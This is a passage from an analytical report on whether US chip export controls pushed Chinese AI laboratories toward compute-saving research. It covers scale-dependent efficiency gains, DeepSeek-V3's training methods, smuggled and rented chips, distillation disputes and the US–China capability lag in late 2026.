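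| σ | People do all the work | Agents do half of it | Agents do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 25% |

If agents do all the work, research effort falls to a quarter of its previous level whatever σ is, because compute and labour have both fallen to a quarter. Compute is then no scarcer relative to labour than before, so the shortage gives the laboratory no particular reason to favour compute-saving over labour-saving research.

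The evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October, mainly by helping human researchers. AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

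OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend points toward AI that can develop its own successor, "given enough compute".

Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. This does not mean that research went four times as fast, since experiments still took time and chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a disagreement about what it would take to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times the reported gain. The post's author guessed that people working five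 times as fast would be enough, and a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives about eight times.

This is largely a disagreement about σ. If compute has a weight of two thirds and progress is proportional to research effort, Anthropic's figure implies a σ of about 0.7, the AI Futures Project's a σ of 1, and the Redwood author's a σ of about 2. People who have looked closely at the same laboratory disagree about whether compute and labour are complements or substitutes. With a σ of 0.5, no increase in labour could double progress, because the limit would be 1.5 times its original rate.

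If a new method halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many agents. Forethought adds that more efficient training lets a laboratory run more experiments on models of a given capability. Past improvements would then reduce the compute needed to find later ones, which is one of the few ways a chip shortage could raise effective compute.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, so that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating, those 4.5 points would have to double research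 effort again, an increase of roughly 15% per point. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported came after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9% is too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains, but they expect the figure to rise.

There is also some evidence that laboratories cannot speed up research much just by running more agents. In another study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at greater expense.

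*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is more optimistic about self-sustaining acceleration. In its model, AI research labour is the compute that runs agents multiplied by how efficiently they use it. Progress accelerates on its own only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and also becomes efficient fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability. Efficiency was usually the weaker of the two. Each doubling of cumulative research made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain required.

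Neither of Tadepalli's conditions includes the number of chips, so a permanent cut in compute would delay the acceleration but not prevent it. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that lost three quarters of its chips would need about 18 months to regain its old supply of AI labour. In that time, a rival that kept its chips and improved just as fast would have quadrupled its supply. The real delay would probably be longer, since the cut would also slow the research that raises efficiency. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

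Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting limit on compute could change which algorithms researchers look for. Developers have had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs while their compute kept growing. If it stopped growing, they might find methods that make ever better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

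## Which efficiency gains need large scale, and who benefits from them

Some compute-saving methods cut a large laboratory's compute needs severalfold but a small one's only slightly. A chip shortage can therefore reduce what a laboratory gains from new ideas, including its own. If the laboratory publishes an idea, rivals with more chips can use it too.

### Measuring what a method saves

The usual measure of a method's benefit is its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute a developer needs to reach a given performance with the old method divided by the compute needed with the new one. If training a model to a certain loss takes 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations with the old method and 10^20 with the new one, the gain is 3, and the developer's algorithmic efficiency triples.

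An efficiency gain is scale-dependent if its size changes with the amount of compute used, and scale-independent if it doesn't. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method with a twofold gain at 10^15 operations and a 1,000-fold gain at 10^25. A developer limited to 10^15 operations would see only the twofold gain and would hardly notice the breakthrough.

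### Transformers and the networks they replaced

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how the gain from the transformer depends on scale. It compared transformers, which can process many tokens at once, with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text one token at a time. None of the models trained had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the stricter level of 2.5.

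The ratio grows because a transformer makes better use of extra compute. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times as much compute cuts a transformer's excess loss by about 19% and an LSTM's by about 14%. The same curves imply that a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's compute gains about 40% less from switching to transformers. With very little compute, switching can be a mistake. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found that in speech recognition, LSTMs did better than transformers at small model sizes, though the trend favoured transformers as models grew.

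Most other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every scale. Removing four later refinements from the transformer, such as newer ways of encoding word order, reduced its efficiency by a similar factor in small and larger models. Together, the scale-independent changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 10, and most contributed a factor of less than 2 each.

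The researchers extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two scale-dependent changes: the switch to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only about 20 times. However, the 2023 estimate is for tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments used. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25% moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860 times. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the gain grows with scale than of its size in 2023.

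They also counted mixture-of-experts, a design that splits a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. This was probably too low for large developers. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 300 models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group and finds that the gain grows with compute. It estimates a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 operations for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

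Scale-dependent gains make it harder to tell how much developers have invented. If developers keep the same transformer design but train larger models each year, their efficiency will appear to rise when compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculated an apparent improvement of 63% a year for one such series of models, although the series did not improve at all relative to ordinary transformers. Researchers who credit a chip shortage with a rise in efficiency therefore have to check that larger training runs did not cause it.

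If most gains need scale, a limit on compute slows progress more than past trends suggest. Forethought used an earlier version of these estimates to calculate that, if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of that slower progress came from the switch to transformers. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and prohibit research on algorithms, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that the cap would depend less on such a ban if most gains need scale.

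These estimates cover only the initial training on text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale too, partly because a small model succeeds too rarely to learn much, but no published work shows how these gains change with compute.

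### Gains available to small developers

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked what this distinction means for export controls. They call an advance compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps at every scale. From published results, they estimated efficiency gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, had gains of only about 1.7 times each.

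They then tested several methods on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention and multi-query attention reduce the resources needed for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode the order of the tokens. FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to suit a GPU's memory. The table gives each method's compute-equivalent gain over the unmodified model, and a figure below 1 means the method made the model less compute-efficient.

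| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

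The compute-dependent methods did badly in the smaller model and made roughly no difference in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues expected this pattern, but they could not afford to train models large enough for these methods to show a clear benefit. Their figures for the larger model may be slightly too low, because both methods finished with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by their definition means a gain of at least 1.

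The compute-independent methods helped at both sizes, but helped the larger model less. Two sizes are too few to show whether the decline would continue. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a similar decline when they compared optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The best new optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast as the standard one in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. Some earlier claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned standard optimiser.

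Efficiency gains that shrink with scale suit a laboratory short of chips, because it can test them with little compute and a rival with more compute benefits less from copying them. But the known examples are small. A laboratory that has lost three quarters of its chips needs a fourfold gain to get back to where it was, and a faster optimiser gives at most a 1.4-fold gain.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls can slow progress but not stop it, because a country could keep making compute-independent advances even if its compute never grew. They also think the controls do real damage, since the most valuable advances tend to need scale. Their experiments support the view that a restricted developer can keep improving but do not address the capability test.

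### When rivals adopt the method too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of efficiency improvements that everyone can use. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, can reach higher performance with the same budget.

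In the invented example used to compare the three tests, the restriction left the target with 40 units of compute and the sender with 200. Suppose both have an efficiency of 2 when the target publishes a new method, and a worrying capability appears at 200 units of effective compute.

| Effect of the new method | Target's effective compute | Sender's effective compute | Sender's lead | Does the target have the capability? |
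|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | 80 | 400 | 5.0-fold | No |
| Triples both sides' efficiency | 240 | 1,200 | 5.0-fold | Yes |
| Triples the sender's efficiency but only doubles the target's | 160 | 1,200 | 7.5-fold | No |
| Triples the target's efficiency but only doubles the sender's | 240 | 800 | 3.3-fold | Yes |

When the method triples both sides' efficiency, the ratio between them does not change, but the target gains the capability. If ordinary progress doubles efficiency every year, the target would otherwise have needed about 16 months to get from 80 units to 200. The sender, which already had the capability, reaches 1,200 units and may discover new capabilities. A method whose gain grows with scale increases the sender's lead, even though the target invented it. In every row, the sender's lead is larger than the twofold lead it would have had without the restriction, so none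 of these outcomes meets the gap test.

A government that imposed the restriction to stay ahead can therefore welcome its rival's publications, but not if it wanted to keep a particular capability from the rival, because the access effect lets the rival reach that capability sooner. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader still reaches a dangerous capability first and can use the time to prepare, for example by using its stronger models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work as well in biology, where a strong model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had designed.

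### Secret methods and special hardware

The sender gains nothing from a method it cannot learn or cannot use. In the original example, the restriction met the gap test only when the target kept its methods secret.

American laboratories have also become secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread only through leaks, when employees change jobs, or when someone else has the same idea. As long as Chinese laboratories keep releasing models openly, American developers can probably learn more from Chinese methods than Chinese developers can from American ones, which makes it harder for a restriction to meet the gap test.

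*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how much developers' private advantages matter. It separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, and the developer on the scores of 809 models in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Private advantages mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, and private methods contributed about as much to this as shared progress did.

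A secret method is thus more likely to help a laboratory reach a fixed threshold with little compute than to help it overtake the leader. The estimates for individual companies are less reliable. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But these figures include the benefits of better data and of learning from a larger "teacher" model, which a laboratory with few chips may not be able to train. Efficiency also varied greatly between models from the same company.

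Rivals sometimes know about a method but gain little from it because their hardware is different. FlashAttention cut training time on GPUs from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger model that Sanderson and colleagues trained, without reducing the number of operations. Similar code written for a Chinese chip would not directly help users of Nvidia chips, though they might be able to adapt the idea. Likewise, a technique for coping with slow connections between chips is of little use to a laboratory whose chips have fast ones.

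Custom chips can also favour the country imposing the restrictions. Google, Amazon and Meta design some of their own AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect these companies' own teams to pay less for them and get them earlier than outside customers do.

### When more compute stops mattering

A developer with less compute can also catch up without inventing anything if extra compute eventually makes little difference. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training a model with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper computing and better algorithms, which together multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by 3.9 each year. Excess loss is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.155.

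On these assumptions, the richer developer's advantage grows and then shrinks. It peaks after a little over three years, when the difference in loss is about 24% of the excess loss that both started with. After ten years, the richer developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the difference has fallen to about 10%. After 20 years it is about 1%.

This calculation assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally, which the experiments with LSTMs give reason to doubt. If gains grow with scale, the developer on a fixed budget improves more slowly and takes longer to catch up. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that the difference in loss still disappears eventually, as long as some progress keeps reaching everyone.

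Whether a small difference in loss matters depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the difference between two such developers always disappears on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, the difference persists or grows unless the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

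There is no upper limit on the length of task that an AI agent can complete. Suppose that one wrong step ruins a task, and that the leading developer's agent errs on 0.5% of steps while a rival's errs on 1%. The leader's agent has an even chance of completing a task of 138 steps, and the rival's has an even chance at 69. If the error rates later fall to 0.02% and 0.1%, the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.08 percentage points, but the task lengths rise to 3,465 and 693 steps, so the leader's advantage grows from twofold to fivefold.

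In chess, both kinds of measure apply. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so more compute is no use to someone who only wants to beat people, but it still helps against another chess program. Military and commercial rivalry is often like a match between two programs, because even a slightly better model may win. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can be very profitable.

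Some dangerous uses, such as guiding a novice through a hazardous biological procedure, need only a fixed level of skill. For these, Fogelson and colleagues describe compute controls as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling". The delay may still be worth having, and its end would not mean that the controls had backfired, because the target of the controls would have reached the same level of skill sooner without them.

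## What Chinese laboratories did with fewer chips

DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of a developer that innovated because it was short of chips. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which it described as comparable to leading American models and said cost less than $6 million to train. If the US controls prompted its methods, those methods should save what the controls had made scarce, and they should have been less useful to laboratories with plenty of chips.

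### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 rule. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the H800 as similar to the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. But the H800 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI, and the link between chips in the same machine runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

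The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens accounted for 2.664 million of them and lasted less than two months. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the total cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It stated that this cost excluded earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster.

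OpenAI was estimated to have used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training in 2024. If DeepSeek's ratio was the same, the experiments behind V3 would have cost another $50 million. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated DeepSeek and High-Flyer's spending on AI servers at $1.63 billion, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

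Some of DeepSeek's experiments needed a lot of compute. It tested its 8-bit training method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. One run of the larger test model took about 4% as much arithmetic as training V3, based on operation counts from Zhao and colleagues. A laboratory with far fewer chips could not have run many tests of that size.

### How the main methods work

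V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts. A scoring rule sends each token to the eight experts that suit it best, and one additional expert handles every token. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's training comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

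Mixture-of-experts models waste chips when most tokens go to a few experts. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but this can make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided the penalty by slightly lowering the routing scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raising those of underused ones.

A second method, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is in use. While writing a reply, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it does not have to compute them again. DeepSeek's method stores them in compressed form, which takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes about 7 gigabytes instead of about 52, so each chip can serve more users.

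DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and in theory double the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range. If a whole table of numbers shares one scale, a single very large entry can force the small ones to round to zero, so DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, its software regularly moved the running totals to more precise storage. In trials on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

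The last group of methods deals with communication. V3's experts are spread over many machines with eight chips each, and sending tokens between them would have taken about as long as the computing. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that sends the data for one batch while the chips compute another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. A token crosses the network once for each machine it needs, and the faster links inside the machine then pass it to the right chips. Finally, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a single calculation among several chips, because it requires constant traffic over the link that Nvidia had slowed down.

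### How well the methods match the restriction

| Method | What it mainly saves | Did Nvidia reduce this on the H800 to comply? | Would the method help on an H100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Arithmetic | No | Yes |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory | No | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic time and memory | No | Yes |
| At most four machines per token | Traffic between machines | No | Yes |
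| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a machine | Yes | Less |

DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is the clearest sign that the controls shaped its research, because slower links were the H800's only disadvantage compared with the H100. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with limited bandwidth.

But DeepSeek's methods match the restriction less closely than they seem to. The rule slowed the links inside a machine, while much of DeepSeek's effort went into reducing traffic between machines, which the H800 handled as well as the H100. The links inside a machine are about four times as fast as the network on the H800, and would be about nine times as fast on the H100. Limiting each token to four machines would reduce network traffic equally on either chip. Only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism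 clearly follows from the restriction. That decision was substitution in the sense used earlier, because DeepSeek chose among known ways of dividing the work, although it had to invent some of the software that made the alternative efficient.

Compressed attention memory came too early to be a response to US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024, and the restrictions came only that December, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes.

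The controls could still have encouraged all these methods by limiting the number of chips. DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. A laboratory with so few chips has good reason to save arithmetic and memory. This is weak evidence that the controls led to the methods, though, because any laboratory with a small budget, in China or elsewhere, has the same reason.

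Laboratories with no chip shortage had also worked on most of these ideas. Google researchers published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which lets it generate text about 1.8 times as fast. It took that idea from researchers at Meta. According to CSIS, American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's other methods and kept them secret, but others were new.

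Whether V3 was unusually efficient for its date depends on the comparison. CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 in December 2024, 21 months after its release, should have taken about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 took a little under a fifth, but it was also a better model than the original GPT-4. V3's tenfold saving per token over Llama 3.1 405B, which was only five months old, is far ahead of the trend, but Meta had chosen not to use mixture-of-experts.

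DeepSeek had commercial reasons to economise too. High-Flyer was working hard on efficient computing before the controls, because trading firms profit from being slightly faster than their rivals. All this suggests that the controls influenced how DeepSeek divided work among its chips, but there is little sign that they caused its largest savings.

### Later work on attention and 4-bit models

Since V3, Chinese laboratories have tried to reduce the computation that attention requires. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention. DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a model that processes short summaries of earlier passages, then only the most relevant passages in full, along with the most recent text. Linear attention replaces the store of keys and values, which grows with the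 text, with a summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), the Beijing laboratory Moonshot used linear attention in three out of every four layers and reduced the size of the store by up to 75%.

These methods suit a shortage of chips for serving users, but interest in them extends beyond China. Researchers at two American universities developed Mamba-2, which Zhao and colleagues name as a promising design. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

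The history of 4-bit models is similar. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, stores the parameters of its experts as 4-bit numbers. OpenAI had done the same three months earlier with its openly available gpt-oss models, although it had far more chips. The controls may have influenced Moonshot's choice of number format. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China, have circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, and Moonshot chose a whole-number format that does not need them.

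The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. The model has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The US rule on rented compute took effect only four days before the release, so it cannot have prompted the research. Having fewer parameters saves memory but not necessarily arithmetic, since a model can use the same parameters several times.

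### Research topics before and after October 2022

Only one study appears to have tested whether Chinese researchers as a group turned toward saving compute after the controls began, which would be better evidence than individual inventions. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted online from 2022 to 2025 for terms connected with saving compute or memory. They tracked the difference between the number of authors at Chinese institutions and the number at American ones. After the controls, the difference moved in China's favour in areas such as model compression and more efficient fine-tuning.

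This is weak evidence for the research test, because Jin and colleagues compared numbers of contributions, not shares of all AI research. Suppose China and America each produce 10,000 AI papers a quarter, a tenth of them about efficiency. If China's output then doubles and America's grows by half, with efficiency still a tenth of both, the difference in efficiency papers rises from 0 to 500 even though neither country has shifted its research toward efficiency.

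The data also include only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether China was already moving that way. ChatGPT was released less than two months after the first rule, and its success drew researchers everywhere to work on language models. Many of the search terms are about running small models on phones and other devices, which has little to do with a shortage of data-centre chips.

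Jin and colleagues also looked at GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the weeks around four US policy announcements. Programmers copied language-model projects more often after the announcements, by 0.143 copies per project per week in China and 0.012 in the US. But they inferred programmers' countries from the time of day, and copying a project is not inventing anything. The release of DeepSeek V3 within five weeks of the last announcement would also have increased copying in any case.

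Nobody has yet shown that the controls raised the share of Chinese AI research devoted to saving compute. The 2007 rule on exports to China is still much better evidence that losing American goods leads Chinese firms to do more research.

### Chips that the controls did not stop

Chinese laboratories may also have made progress because they had more chips than the rules suggest. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the controls, when only four other companies in China had as many. The H800 then remained legal for a year. CSIS reports that US officials had expected the controls to leave Chinese buyers with a chip from 2017, and that they realised their mistake by December 2022 but did not correct it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, though not all of this was for AI.

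DeepSeek trained V3 under a mild restriction. RAND points out that if the controls had worked properly, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing performance. V3's success therefore doesn't show what a Chinese laboratory would do with chips that slow.

Smuggling became worthwhile once the H800 was banned. In mid-2024 journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. SemiAnalysis claimed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, which have never been legal in China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a December 2025 report by The Information that DeepSeek had built a new model using thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched"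 and said it had seen no evidence of it. There is no public proof of either claim about DeepSeek.

Renting chips abroad is better documented. Hutong Research estimates that data centres outside China supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this rented supply to grow from the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*).

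A Chinese company could combine several of these routes. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a study of the technology company Tencent, found that Tencent had used restricted A100s in its research and that Chinese laboratories had also trained strong models on weaker chips that were still legal.

### Learning from American models

A laboratory can save some compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already run the experiments and training behind those answers. American laboratories distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service generally forbid competitors from distilling their models.

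OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often answered "ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. These replies alone prove little, since a model could learn to give them from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly switched to models from Google and Meta. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work.

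Z.ai had a similar problem. It planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A source told Reuters that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation. If so, some apparently cheap Chinese research depended on expensive American research. Distillation works best when someone else has a stronger model to learn from, so it could help a laboratory reduce a rival's lead but would be much less useful for overtaking that rival.

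### The dispute over DeepSeek

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. In its account, American laboratories feel little pressure to use compute efficiently because they can always buy more, whereas Chinese engineers cannot, so they look for new training methods. It predicted that once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both plenty of compute and the habit of using it efficiently.

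RAND and CSIS both replied that every leading laboratory already tries to save compute. That is a good reason not to give the controls all the credit for DeepSeek's methods, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect. A company that already wants to save compute will want to save more when it cannot buy chips, just as American manufacturers were already saving fuel before 1973 and did so faster afterwards. CSIS concedes that Chinese firms gave priority to methods that suited the H800.

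RAND's second reply is that a shortage of compute also limits experiments. It adds that if less compute led to better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field instead of companies with more than $500 million worth of chips. This is a good argument against answering yes on the capability test, but start-ups could well be more inventive about saving compute and still have weaker models.

CSIS asks how far ahead China would be without the controls, a question Brookings needs to answer and doesn't. CSIS's own answer, that China might already have overtaken the US, is speculation. Brookings also acknowledges a thriving black market in chips and the use of rented chips abroad. The more chips Chinese laboratories got in these ways, the less scarcity can explain their success.

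DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not think the controls had helped. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". By his account, Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS attributes this to the H800's slower links, but that seems too large a penalty for V3, since DeepSeek reported overlapping nearly all communication with computation. If Liang's figure is right for Chinese laboratories in general, the controls would have had to make their algorithms two to four times as efficient as they would otherwise have been just to offset the handicap.

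CSIS also notes that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any chip it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. This matters for the gap test. In the invented example used to compare the three tests, the restriction took 60 units of compute from the target. If the sender receives those units, it has 260 instead of 200. If the target then reaches an efficiency of 3 while the sender stays at 2, the sender's lead is 4.3-fold instead of 3.3-fold. This effect lasts only as long as chips are in short supply worldwide.

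DeepSeek published nearly all its methods, and American laboratories soon began to adapt them, so its case favours RAND and CSIS on the gap test. Brookings has a reasonable argument on the research test, though the evidence is thin. Neither side has a measurement for the capability test, but Liang's complaint and the size of DeepSeek's cluster suggest the company would have done better with more chips.

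### How far behind China was in late 2026

In early 2025 CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which implies a lag of roughly half a year. By 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Open models lagged further in cybersecurity, by six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

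CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, was growing about 13.8-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory three months behind has about half the leader's effective compute, and one six months behind has a little over a quarter. Estimates of the lag leave out models that American laboratories have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

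So China caught up somewhat while the controls were in force. That does not meet the gap test, because China might have caught up further without them. Much of the progress also came while Chinese laboratories could still rent American chips and learn from American models, and both are becoming harder.

Several companies expect the new US rule to slow them down. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said less access to advanced chips "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of Tencent's model. Alibaba may build fewer data centres than it had planned. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing abroad, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. The restrictions could also delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

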